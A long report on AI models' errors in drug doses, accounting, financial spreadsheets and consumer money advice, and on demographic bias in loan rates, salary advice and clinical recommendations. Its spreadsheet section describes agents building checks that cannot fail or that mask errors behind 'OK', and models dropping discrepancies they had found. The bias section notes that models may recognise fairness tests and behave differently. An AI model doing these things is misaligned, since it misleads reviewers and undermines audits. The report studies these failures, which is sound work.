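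ChatGPT-4 exceeded the safe limit in nine of ten cases, by an average of 198%. Copilot gave a dose in nine cases and exceeded the limit in six. The worst answers were for mixtures, in which two drugs add to each other's toxicity. For one mixture, the lidocaine limit was 40 mg, and both chatbots gave 270 mg. Gemini usually failed visibly, by recommending a specialist instead of giving a dose. It gave a dose range in only three cases, and two of those were too high.

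These rates depend on a strict standard, which Suppan and colleagues took from a dose calculator their own group had developed. Many anaesthetists use a simpler rule based on weight alone. By that rule, ChatGPT-4's rate of unsafe answers falls from 90% to 40% and Copilot's from 67% to 33%, which is still far too high for drugs that can stop the heart. The scoring also counted every dose below the limit as safe. In one case, Copilot's answer was 33.75 mg of ropivacaine against a limit of 123.75 mg, and a patient who received so little might feel the operation.

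ChatGPT-4o's perfect score on the nurses' questions differs sharply from ChatGPT-4's failures on the anaesthetic cases, although OpenAI had released both models by that June. The arithmetic was easy in both studies, but the nurses' questions stated the rule, while the anaesthetic cases required the model to know it and apply every adjustment. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the same kind of error in 2026 when it left out a radiotherapy correction.

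### Doses on which experts disagree

Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) chose harder cases in *User Beware*: a young woman whose kidneys had suddenly failed, and an 11-year-old and a two-year-old on continuous dialysis. Dialysis removes antibiotics from the blood at a rate that depends on the machine's settings, and published guidance is sparse. Between July and September 2025, six investigators entered the same questions about two antibiotics into six chatbots, mostly using the free versions. ChatGPT ran GPT-5 at the time, and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash.

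The investigators agreed beforehand on reference doses from the research literature. They also compared the answers with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use. For the third column below, one investigator per chatbot asked each question three times and measured how far the recommended daily doses rose above the lowest.

| Chatbot | Agreement with literature | Agreement with Lexicomp | Average variation on repeat | Answers that mentioned uncertainty |
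|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 50% | 9 of 18 |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 126% | 1 of 18 |
| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% | 108% | 18 of 18 |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% | 263% | 6 of 18 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 41.7% | 469% | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% | 248% | 6 of 18 |

Agreement with the literature averaged 63%, but the other 37% is not an error rate, because experts often recommend a range for such patients and the investigators counted a refusal to give a dose as disagreement. Claude's agreement fell from 69.3% to 27.7% when the same answers were compared with a different reference.

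The repeated questions give stronger evidence of error because their answers can be compared with each other, without a reference. A variation of 469% means the highest daily dose was 5.7 times the lowest, and in the most extreme case it was about 11 times. Two such doses for the same patient can hardly both be right. ChatGPT's doses varied the most, and none of its 18 main answers mentioned any uncertainty. A doctor who asked once would have seen one dose and no sign that asking again might produce a very different one.

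Correct working can make a wrong dose more convincing, as in one of Claude's answers. For the two-year-old, who weighed 10 kg, Claude correctly converted the dialysis setting into a clearance of about 1,390 mL an hour. It then recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day, although the literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg. It also described its dose as 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour, ten times the correct figure of 1.3 to 1.7. Hambrick and colleagues warn that equations can make an answer more dangerous than no answer, because a hurried reader may take them as proof.

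### Tools built for clinicians

OpenEvidence did best in that comparison. All 18 of its answers cited real and relevant sources, but its agreement with Lexicomp on dosing was only 72.3%.

In a UW–Madison School of Pharmacy study published in September 2026, Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found that, besides the dangerously high dose of a heart drug, OpenEvidence had answered a question about managing a miscarriage with research that did not apply to it. This resembles the defibrillator advice that cited a source about a different type of machine. The findings show that such errors occur in a tool that, by its maker's count, almost two-thirds of US physicians use, but they don't show how often. Bergsbaken recommends using AI tools together with other references.

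Doximity, which sells a competing AI assistant to doctors and hospitals, released its own dosing research in October 2026. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company found many dosing errors in general-purpose models and greater accuracy in its own new dose-checking tool. The independent studies make the first finding easy to believe, but the second is a company's assessment of its own product. *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) describes reliability as a major part of how Doximity now competes. Until someone without a stake repeats the test, hospitals have no good reason to treat its results as error rates for the general-purpose models or for Doximity's tool.

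### From a wrong number to an injured patient

These dosing and calculation studies measured what models wrote in response to invented cases, exam questions or test prompts, and none followed a patient who received a wrong dose. A larger study from 2026, NOHARM, covered 24 AI systems and estimated what would happen if somebody acted on their advice. Fierce Healthcare's *Doximity bets big on hospital adoption of enterprise AI* reports that following the advice unchecked could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases.

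That figure describes potential harm across whole consultations, in which numbers play only a part. According to Fortune (2026), 76.6% of the harmful errors were omissions. Wrong doses and scores probably make up only part of the remaining quarter. The results also have commercial value. Doximity's assistant ranked first, and the head of OpenEvidence disputed its score, arguing that a rigorous study would not allow retests.

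Evidence from AI note-taking tools is closer to daily practice. Cortico, a vendor of clinic software, reports that Ontario's Auditor General evaluated 20 government-approved tools in May 2026, and that all 20 produced inaccurate notes and 60 per cent recorded a different medication. This account is second-hand, and it too concerns errors in text, with no count of patients who took the wrong drug.

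A model's dosing error harms a patient only if no one stops it and the wrong dose does damage. Suppose a model gives 10,000 dosing answers and 3% are wrong enough to matter. If doctors, pharmacists and nurses stop 90% of those errors, 30 wrong doses reach patients, and if 10% of those doses do damage, three patients are harmed. The dosing studies measure only the first of these rates, often on cases that specialists picked for their difficulty. Multiplying one of their percentages by the number of doctors who use AI would give a meaningless estimate of how many patients are harmed.

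The drug also affects how much time there is to correct a mistake. Nearly all the chatbot answers in the kidney study recommended measuring the antibiotic level in the patient's blood, which can reveal a wrong dose after treatment has begun. An anaesthetist who has injected too much lidocaine has no similar chance to correct the dose. *Don't stop the heart*, a preprint from June 2026, points out that even a small error with potassium, which hospitals give routinely to correct low levels, can cause a fatal heart rhythm. It criticises an earlier benchmark for testing potassium doses with a single rule that leaves out most of what makes the decision dangerous.

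The lack of much evidence of harm is only weak evidence of safety, because an injury from a wrong number can look like something else. Medication errors were common before language models. A 2022 review that Levin and colleagues cite put the rate at 31% for children and 13% for adults, so a few more would hardly stand out. If the 80-year-old woman bleeds, her chart will show a recognised side effect of enoxaparin at the standard dose for her weight. A hospital could find patients like her by recalculating clearance for everyone on the drug, but it could tell whether a model or a person had left out the 0.85 only if it had kept the model's answer.

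## How often are the financial numbers wrong, and how do the errors spread?

A wrong figure in a company's accounts feeds into other figures, whereas a wrong dose usually affects one patient. Suppose a company buys a delivery van for $36,000 on the first day of its financial year and expects to use it for six years. Accountants record every transaction in at least two accounts, with total debits equal to total credits. The correct entry adds $36,000 to the vehicles account and subtracts $36,000 from the cash account. The company then records an expense of $6,000 a year as the van wears out.

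Now suppose a language model files the van purchase under vehicle repairs. The accounts then show a $36,000 expense in the first year instead of $6,000 of depreciation, so profit is $30,000 too low. In each of the next five years, profit is $6,000 too high because the depreciation is missing. If a buyer values the company at eight times its first-year profit, the offer will be $240,000 too low.

The usual tests don't reveal the mistake. Debits equal credits, and the cash balance matches the bank statement because the company did pay $36,000. On the balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes, assets still equal liabilities plus equity (the owners' share) because assets and equity are both $30,000 too low, before tax, at the end of the first year.

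In a spreadsheet, the effect of an error depends on where it enters. If a forecast omits a single $100 expense, cash is $100 too high in every later period. If it omits the same expense every month, cash is $1,200 too high after a year. An error in a growth rate compounds, so a forecast that uses 6% annual growth instead of 5.7% overstates revenue by 0.3% after one year and by 2.9% after ten.

### Many small steps and one wrong scale

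Small error rates compound over a long ledger or calculation. A model that is 99% accurate per step completes 100 independent steps without an error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366). To do so 90% of the time, it would need about 99.9% accuracy per step.

Errors in real ledgers are rarely independent. A model that records one of a supplier's invoices incorrectly will probably make the same mistake on the rest. In an extreme case, a model might get all 100 entries right for each of 99 companies and all 100 wrong for another. Its accuracy per entry would be 99%, and 99% of the ledgers would be clean, compared with 37% if the errors were independent. But the one bad ledger would contain 100 similar errors.

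Scale errors are even more regular. Companies often print their accounts in thousands or millions and state the unit once, at the top of the table. Suppose a company reports revenue of 4,200 and profit of 630, both in millions of dollars, and a model reads both as thousands. The model's figures are then $4.2 million instead of $4.2 billion for revenue and $630,000 instead of $630 million for profit, but the profit margin is still 15%. If the model misreads the whole report this way, every amount is wrong by a factor of 1,000, but the ratios between amounts are still correct.

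An analyst who checks margins, growth rates and debt ratios will therefore find nothing odd. The error shows only when someone compares an amount with something outside the misread report, such as a bank balance or a tax payment. If the model misread just one table, the error would be easier to notice, because a ratio of a figure from that table to one from a correctly read table would be off by a factor of 1,000.

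A number can also have the wrong sign. If a bookkeeper records a $5,000 payment as a receipt, cash is wrong by $10,000. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026) tested whether models could label figures in financial reports by type, period and side of the ledger. Among the figures they identified, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 put about 19% on the wrong side, compared with 5.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. All three were better at telling a balance on one date from an amount covering a period, with at least 98% accuracy.

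### Closing the books

At the end of each month, accountants close the books by recording the remaining transactions, comparing the ledger with outside records and settling the balances. Lee's *AI In Accounting* describes how Penrose Labs, a research team in New York, tested models on this job in summer 2025. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the test, called AccountingBench, used one year of a real business's finances. After one month, the best models' balances were within about 1% of the accountant's, but later in the year they were more than 15% off.

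Twelve monthly errors of 1%, all in the same direction, would add up to only about 12%, which suggests that the models did worse in later months than in the first. Someone who had tried them for only a month would have had little warning of this. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that test, so its scores are out of date, but an uncorrected error in one month's closing balance still carries over into the next month's opening balance.

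*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six later models on 710 invented sets of company records. The sets contain documents such as invoices, bank statements and contracts, along with some irrelevant ones. The model has to write the journal entries (the individual debits and credits), cite a document for each entry and produce a final balance sheet. In 230 sets, the documents contradict each other, and the model should report the contradiction and leave the balance sheet empty.

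On the 480 consistent sets, GPT-5 did best, getting 46.5% of its balance sheets exactly right. It ran at low reasoning effort, and most of the other five models were cheaper or older, so the result is a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

The researchers also ran each model's entries through ordinary ledger software to see what balance sheet those entries should have produced. DeepSeek Chat's own balance sheets were right 6.7% of the time, but the software produced the right balance sheet from its entries 47.3% of the time. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points. These models often wrote usable entries but added them up wrongly, which a company can avoid by having software do the adding.

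Software can't supply entries the model left out. Grok-4.3 submitted only 40% of the expected entries, so its balance sheets were incomplete, even though they agreed fairly well with the entries it did submit. An omitted transaction leaves no imbalance, because its debit and credit are both missing.

Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers studied most closely, left out entries (1,033) or added ones that didn't belong (584) more often than it made arithmetic errors (202). Its balance sheets were right 95% of the time on the simplest sets and 2% on the hardest, which combined problems such as foreign currency and deferred tax. In a smaller sample, 52% of its entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. A reviewer who followed such a citation would check a correct number against the wrong evidence, and might well replace it with a wrong one.

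When documents contradicted each other, the six models failed to notice in 270 of 1,380 attempts, about one in five. Tumpati and colleagues tried to reduce errors by showing three of the models how their balance sheets differed from their own entries and letting them revise once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of identifying contradictions fell by 52 points. The feedback concerned only mismatched totals, and the researchers think it pushed models to reconcile documents that could not be reconciled. A balance sheet that adds up can therefore hide a contradiction that mismatched totals would have revealed.

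FinBalance's invented records are cleaner than a real company's, with no handwriting or missing pages, so models might score lower on real paperwork. Finance professionals checked a sample, and a certified accountant who reviewed 143 sets rejected none.

DualEntry, which sells accounting software, released a test of 19 models on 101 accounting tasks in March 2026. DualEntry's *AI Accounting Benchmark* (2026) calls the test independent, although the company ran it. GPT-5.4 came first with 77.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 leads a later edition, *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), with 79.2%. On 101 tasks, that difference is about two answers. DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* lists only 12 or 13 questions for each kind of work, so one answer moves the bank reconciliation score by about eight points. The ranking is therefore too coarse for choosing between the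 leading models. DualEntry's conclusion that companies need "system-level controls" also favours its own product.

Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* is also a commercial publication, but it gives more detail about why models fail. More than 40 accounting professionals wrote and solved the tasks. Mercor gives reasoning as the main cause of 79.2% of failures by Anthropic's Fable 5, 75.0% by GPT-5.6 Sol and 59.1% by Muse Spark 1.1. In some cases, a model finds a discrepancy early on but omits or contradicts it in the final journal entry, so a person who receives only that entry does not learn of it.

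### Building a financial model from scratch

Analysts use spreadsheets to forecast a company's results, value it or plan its debts. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, October 2026) introduced MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 such jobs written by finance experts. Each is a workbook with instructions, assumptions and questions. An AI agent, a model that can use software over many steps, has to build the calculations and link its answers to them. The researchers estimate that the longest job would take 33 hours for a modeller with at least three years' experience.

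They tested 20 agents, which combined eight language models with up to four kinds of software, such as a coding tool or an Excel add-in. To pass a task, an agent had to answer every question correctly and fail few of 128 further criteria on matters such as labels, formulas and error checks. Fixed rules graded the answers and 19 of the criteria, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged the remaining 109. Its verdicts matched those of human experts 96.4% of the time.

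The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. Some of the failures concerned layout or reusability, so the pass rate is a poor measure of how often the numbers were wrong. Judged on their answers alone, the top agents solved most of the easy tasks. The best result was 59% on tasks of medium difficulty or above, and 45% on the hardest group.

One wrong answer fails the whole task, so even these figures don't show what share of the numbers were correct. One task has 130 questions, and an agent with an independent 99% chance of getting each one right would pass only 27% of the time. The strict rule makes sense for a valuation that depends on every earlier step, but an agent that fails may still have got most of its figures right. Each agent had only one try at each task, and the researchers didn't measure how often people pass.

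They sorted every attempt with a wrong answer by its main cause:

| Cause | Share of faulty attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Comparing a profit that includes other income with a budget that excludes it |
| Delivery and technical failures | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Errors in building the model | 11% | Including 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
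| Missing sense checks | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product pass 100% |

The causes of faulty attempts differed between stronger and weaker agents. Among the 12 frontier agents, which used Claude and GPT models, 85% of faulty attempts came from misreading or poor judgement and 13% from building or delivering the workbook. For the eight agents using Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen models, the shares were 52% and 47%.

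Frontier agents had fewer faulty attempts overall. Poeltl and colleagues conclude that they made about as many errors of reading and judgement as weaker agents but far fewer building and delivery errors, so reading and judgement account for a larger share of their faulty attempts. For example, if a frontier agent and a weaker one each had 85 attempts spoiled by misreading or poor judgement, the reported shares imply that building or delivery errors would spoil about 13 more for the frontier agent and about 77 more for the weaker one. Part of the difference may come from how the faulty attempts were sorted, since a workbook with no answers can't show whether the agent understood the question.

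Errors of reading and judgement are harder to see because the workbook does what the agent intended. If an agent records a monthly salary as paid twice a month, the formulas still run, payroll flows correctly into profit and cash, and the balance sheet balances. A reviewer has to check the instructions to discover that payroll is double what it should be, whereas a blank answer cell or an Excel error code is visible in the workbook itself. Building errors fall in between, and some, such as one missing loan payment out of 46, can be as hard to spot as a misreading.

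A misreading can look plausible, as one example from the 130-question task shows. The task requires a daily forecast of a company's accounts over ten years and a valuation. The correct answer to one question, the cash movement in the money shareholders have put into the company, is $26.4 million. Seven agents instead gave the total balance, $933.6 million. This is about 35 times the correct answer, but it is an accurate figure from the same accounts, so a reviewer who traced it to its cell would find it there.

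A similar error can occur in the valuation. Excel's standard function for valuing future payments gives a value as of 31 December 2026, but the task requires the value on 20 July 2027. Leaving out those 201 days understates the company's value by about 4% at a discount rate of 8%, which is small enough to be mistaken for a difference of opinion. Only one agent, Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork, answered all 130 questions correctly. It still failed the task, partly because its workbook broke when important inputs changed substantially.

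Many agents added checks that could not find such errors. In one workbook, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years and then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average. In another, Grok 4.6 built a summary cell that showed "OK" unless some check contained the word "FAIL". A broken check contained an Excel error code instead, so the summary still showed "OK". Dozens of workbooks had similar faults, which hide visible Excel errors from anyone who reads only the summary.

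### Financial advice to consumers

Households that ask a chatbot a financial question usually get a paragraph back, with no ledger to check it against. A widely reported figure from September 2026, that chatbots get 57% of financial questions wrong, comes from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn is a British company that sells AI software to financial advice firms. Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (2026) reports that Saturn planned to launch a new product for those firms the same month, so it stood to gain from doubts about general chatbots.

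Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions on topics such as pensions, tax, mortgages and student loans, and ran each question five times, for a total of 10,890 answers. The models included free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that the headline average excludes one model its maker had since retired.

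An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning did best, failing 39% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, failing 82% of the time. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. On hard questions, which combined several tax rules with precise figures, the average failure rate was 88%. But models also failed 46% of the time on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, so the test measured completeness at least as much as numerical skill.

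The breakdown of failures supports the same conclusion. Missing figures, limits or deadlines accounted for 18.4% of failures, and otherwise incomplete answers for 37.1%. If each failed answer is counted in only one category, about 32% of all answers failed because they left something out and about 25% failed for other reasons. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers. "57% wrong" therefore overstates how often a chatbot told people something false, although omitting a tax deadline, for example, can also be expensive.

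An earlier test, scored differently, gave a milder result. The British consumer organisation Which? rated five AI tools on 15 money questions and gave them between 58% and 67% for accuracy. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes a clear numerical error from the test. A tester asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an Isa, a tax-free savings account. The limit was £20,000, but ChatGPT based its advice on the false figure.

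Language models' broad financial advice seems more reliable than their statements of exact rules. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* reports research in which models encouraged people to save more, diversify their investments and take less risk as they aged. The advice often failed to adjust properly when someone lost a job. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice may have a sensible savings plan and still pay a penalty because the chatbot got one tax limit wrong.

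### Which losses are documented

In Saturn's best-known example, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained a pension tax rule incorrectly, in a way that could have led to a £17,500 charge from HMRC, the British tax authority. The loss was projected, because the answer came from a test and no pension holder had asked for it. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, accurately describes the sum as what a user might owe after acting on the answer. Chen (2026), however, writes in *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* that the answer nearly cost "one pension holder" that sum.

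The same is true of an invented rule that student loan borrowers can stop repaying when they move abroad, and of the "tens of thousands of pounds" in the subheading of Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). Chen adds that more than a dozen other outlets corroborated Saturn's findings, but repeating a company's figures does not test them.

There is some evidence of real losses, but most of it doesn't include amounts. The Evidence-Based Investor reports a December 2025 survey of 500 British accountants and bookkeepers by Dext, which sells bookkeeping software. Half knew of businesses that had lost money directly because of AI-generated advice, through overpaid tax, missed allowances or fines. Several respondents may have had the same business in mind, and the survey does not separate wrong numbers from other bad advice. In the United States,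 *80% of Gen Z and millennials are turning to AI* (Coacci, 2025) reports that more than half of young people who used AI for financial advice said it had led them to a poor decision or a mistake. A poor decision may have cost them nothing or been poor only in hindsight.

The accounting and spreadsheet tests caused no financial losses because nobody used the answers to pay a bill or buy a company. Poeltl and colleagues illustrate the potential cost of a spreadsheet mistake with a 2008 case that did not involve AI. Barclays was buying assets from the failed bank Lehman Brothers, and an unclear spreadsheet led it to take on 179 more than it intended.

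## When is the number biased rather than miscalculated?

Suppose a lender uses a language model to suggest mortgage rates, and the model suggests 6.6% for a borrower who wants $300,000 over 30 years. If the lender's fixed pricing formula gives 6.5%, the model has miscalculated, and anyone who reruns the formula will find the error. But if the rate depends on judgement, a loan officer might accept anything from 6.25% to 6.75%, so 6.6% is defensible. It is still biased if the model would have suggested 6.5% for the same borrower under a different name.

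The monthly payment is $1,896 at 6.5% and $1,916 at 6.6%. The bias costs the borrower about $20 a month, or about $7,100 over the term. If 10,000 similar borrowers get the higher rate, together they pay about $71 million more. Recalculating their payments would not reveal a mistake in any of their files.

### Why one file is not enough

Researchers test for this bias by submitting the same file twice with one attribute changed, such as the applicant's name, and comparing the outputs. Economists developed this paired test to study employers, sending them identical CVs under different names. Because the rest of the file stays the same, any difference between the outputs must come from the changed attribute or from chance.

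A model may, by chance, answer the same prompt differently on another run. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) measured this variation before looking for bias. Pain ratings from Ministral 3 14B, a small open model, differed between two runs of an identical prompt 35% of the time, so one pair with two different answers is weak evidence of bias.

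They also calculated the smallest average difference that each test would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × s ÷ √n

Here n is the number of pairs and s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. Suppose the lender's model sets rates in half-point steps. In 100 pairs, changing the name raises the rate by one step in 30, lowers it by one step in 10 and doesn't change it in 60. The average difference is 0.1 points and s is 0.3, so the lender needs about 71 pairs to detect it. Detecting an average difference a fifth as large, with the same s, would take 25 times as many pairs.

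A loan officer who reviews one file can't see what rate the model would have given the same borrower under a different name. Comparing real files from two groups is a weak test because borrowers differ in other ways too. If rates vary between borrowers with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, it takes about 770 files from each group to detect an average difference of 0.1 points, and any difference in creditworthiness between the groups would still distort the result. The lender can test for bias much more effectively by rerunning stored files with only the names changed.

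An average can also hide differences that cancel out. If a model raises the rate for half of the Black applicants and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, the average gap is zero. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), which also swaps the race on loan files, therefore measures both the average gap and how often the rate changes.

### Race and mortgage terms

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, April 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on 1,000 real US mortgage applications. The researchers made six versions of each, pairing a Black or white applicant with a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. The model recommended approval or denial and an interest rate between 3% and 10%, in half-point steps. In further experiments, the researchers replaced the stated race with a name or city that signalled it.

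| Signal of race | Approval rate for Black applicants | Interest rate for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
| Name | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City | No significant difference | 0.06 points higher |

An applicant's name changed the interest rate by the same amount as the bias in the loan example. Stating the applicant's race had a larger effect, especially for people with weak credit. Bowen and colleagues estimate that a Black applicant with a credit score of 654 would pay about $35,700 more interest over 30 years on a $334,000 loan.

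All eight models tested suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. One of them, Meta's Llama 3 8B, approved every application, so a test of approvals alone would have found no bias in it.

Later tests of approvals have found little or no gap. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the name. The model approved 27.3% of applicants with typically white names and 27.1% of those with typically Black names. The decision differed in 22 pairs, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name. By the formula above, 1,500 such pairs are enough to detect a gap of about 0.9 points, so a gap as large as GPT-4 Turbo's 1.3 points would probably have shown up. Two other open models also treated the groups alike.

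In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates. About two of the 36 comparisons would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. After the researchers corrected for this, none remained significant. However, in the least sensitive comparison, the test could miss differences smaller than 0.22 standard deviations.

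Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When shown an earlier request in which identical applications carried different names, the five models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which made the purpose much harder to spot. In those rankings, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference, or more.

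These newer results are good evidence that the large approval gaps of 2024 do not carry over to the models tested. But the 2024 models differed most consistently in the interest rates they gave, and neither newer study tested interest rates.

### Salary advice

Hiring tests show a similar change over time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models about 24,000 pairs of job applications. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, invited candidates with typically white names to a phone interview 2.1 percentage points more often than candidates with typically Black names. The later models either showed no significant gap or favoured candidates with typically Black names by up to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or sex.

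The same model did treat men and women differently when asked to suggest a salary. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models 80,000 times what salary a job candidate should aim for, changing only the candidate's name and pronouns. All four suggested higher salaries for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

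A bias too small to change a yes-or-no answer can still change a salary figure. This may not be the whole explanation, since the two tasks differ in other ways too, but a model that passes a hiring test can clearly still give biased salary advice. Even the smallest gap, $1,594, would add up to about $18,300 over ten years if a woman asked for and got that much less than a man and both salaries rose by 3% a year.

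### Patients with different backgrounds

In the largest study of this bias in medicine, described in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and no further tests more often for those described as low-income. A later review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, reports that models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. Most of these outputs were recommendations, so they show more about who gets a test than about errors in a dose or score.

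In November 2026, Young and Matthews had 17 models rate pain from 0 to 10 and decide on opioids for patients who differed only in race and sex. None of the 1,386 differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On 50 cases written by clinicians, the data ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons of pain ratings. The opioid results were less precise, and a gap of up to 16 percentage points remained possible for some comparisons.

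This null result does not contradict Omar and colleagues, because Young and Matthews used newer models, many of them small or cheap, and did not vary income, housing or sexual orientation. They also found that the choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. For the same white man, Gemma 3 12B recommended the higher opioid dose in 6% of its answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. A hospital that replaced one with the other would change the recommended doses for everyone, and a test for demographic bias would not detect it.

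### When a number in the prompt pulls the answer

A number can also shift an answer. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a figure mentioned earlier, even an irrelevant one. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments that found it in models' estimates, negotiations and decisions. In one of them, models with low confidence shifted towards an anchor even when their original answer was right, while confident models could keep their original answer even when it was wrong. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes earlier work on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in which changing the prompt reduced anchoring only to a limited extent.

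A pilot by Young and Matthews shows how strongly a stated figure can determine a model's clinical rating. Their first six cases included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10. When asked to assess the pain, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.2 3B returned the patient's number every time, Gemma 3 12B 83% of the time, and Ministral 3 14B 61%. The patient's rating is relevant evidence, so this isn't anchoring on an irrelevant figure, but a doctor who took the model's rating as a second opinion would count the patient's rating twice. Copying also made the pilot useless as a test for racial bias, because a copied number cannot vary with race. The researchers removed the ratings before the main study.

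In finance, the closest evidence comes from the negotiation experiments, but a paired test would also work for a valuation. Suppose an analyst gives a model the same company accounts twice, saying the first time that the seller hopes for $40 million and the second time that the seller hopes for $80 million. If the model values the company at $48 million and then at $56 million, the $40 million difference in the seller's hopes has moved the valuation by $8 million, or 20% of that difference. Either valuation might look reasonable to a reviewer, and the model's figure can in turn anchor the reviewer's own judgement.

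### When a difference is justified

A paired test detects a difference, but someone must decide whether it is wrong. Some differences are correct, such as the lower kidney clearance that the Cockcroft–Gault formula gives for women. By contrast, according to the review of Omar and colleagues' study, neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences they found. Testers therefore need to decide in advance which attributes may affect a number, and by how much.

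Researchers disagree about how much of the gap between groups in lending reflects risk. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that measurable risk factors explain most of the racial gap in lenders' denials. It puts the remainder at 1 to 2 percentage points and attributes at least some of that to risk factors missing from the data. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) finds that its controls remove only about half of the raw gaps, and that for several groups even a missing factor as informative as the credit score could not explain the rest.

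Both papers compare different people who applied to real lenders. A paired test avoids much of this dispute because both versions of a file have the same income, debts and credit score. A name or city could still carry information about risks that the file leaves out. Bowen and colleagues checked this for race itself, using 1,000 real loans with known repayment records. Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often. After controls for credit risk, GPT-4 Turbo's interest rates showed a racial gap only when the prompt stated the borrower's race. The higher interest rates therefore did not match a higher risk, at least among borrowers whom lenders had approved.

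*De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) distinguishes between gaps that a model learns from biased past decisions and gaps that reflect real differences in credit scores or debts. Correcting the model addresses the learned bias but does not improve an applicant's credit score.

### Whether prompts or deletions remove the bias

Deleting race from the file removes the largest effect in the 2024 mortgage test, but names and cities still carried part of the signal. A lender can delete those too, but the way a person writes is harder to remove. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite real complaints to the US consumer finance regulator in styles associated with different ages, regions, levels of education and social status. Three AI systems then decided whether each complainant should get money.

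The gaps between groups were at most half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, so wording changed individual decisions much more than any group's average. Some rewrites changed the facts as well as the style, but decisions still differed among the rewrites that passed a check for factual changes.

Priest then had a model rewrite 500 of the complaints in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its social status gap by 87%. In another system, Jev, the rewriting reversed two gaps and did not make individual decisions more consistent.

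Instructing a model to avoid bias has also had mixed results. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared, but the interest rate gap fell only from 0.35 to 0.14 points. On the $300,000 loan, 0.14 points still costs about $10,000 over 30 years. An instruction to comply with fair lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

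A prompt can also create a racial gap in approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann found prompts that never mentioned race but made Gemma 3 approve far fewer applicants with typically Black names. A lender that rewrites its prompt therefore has to run the paired test again.

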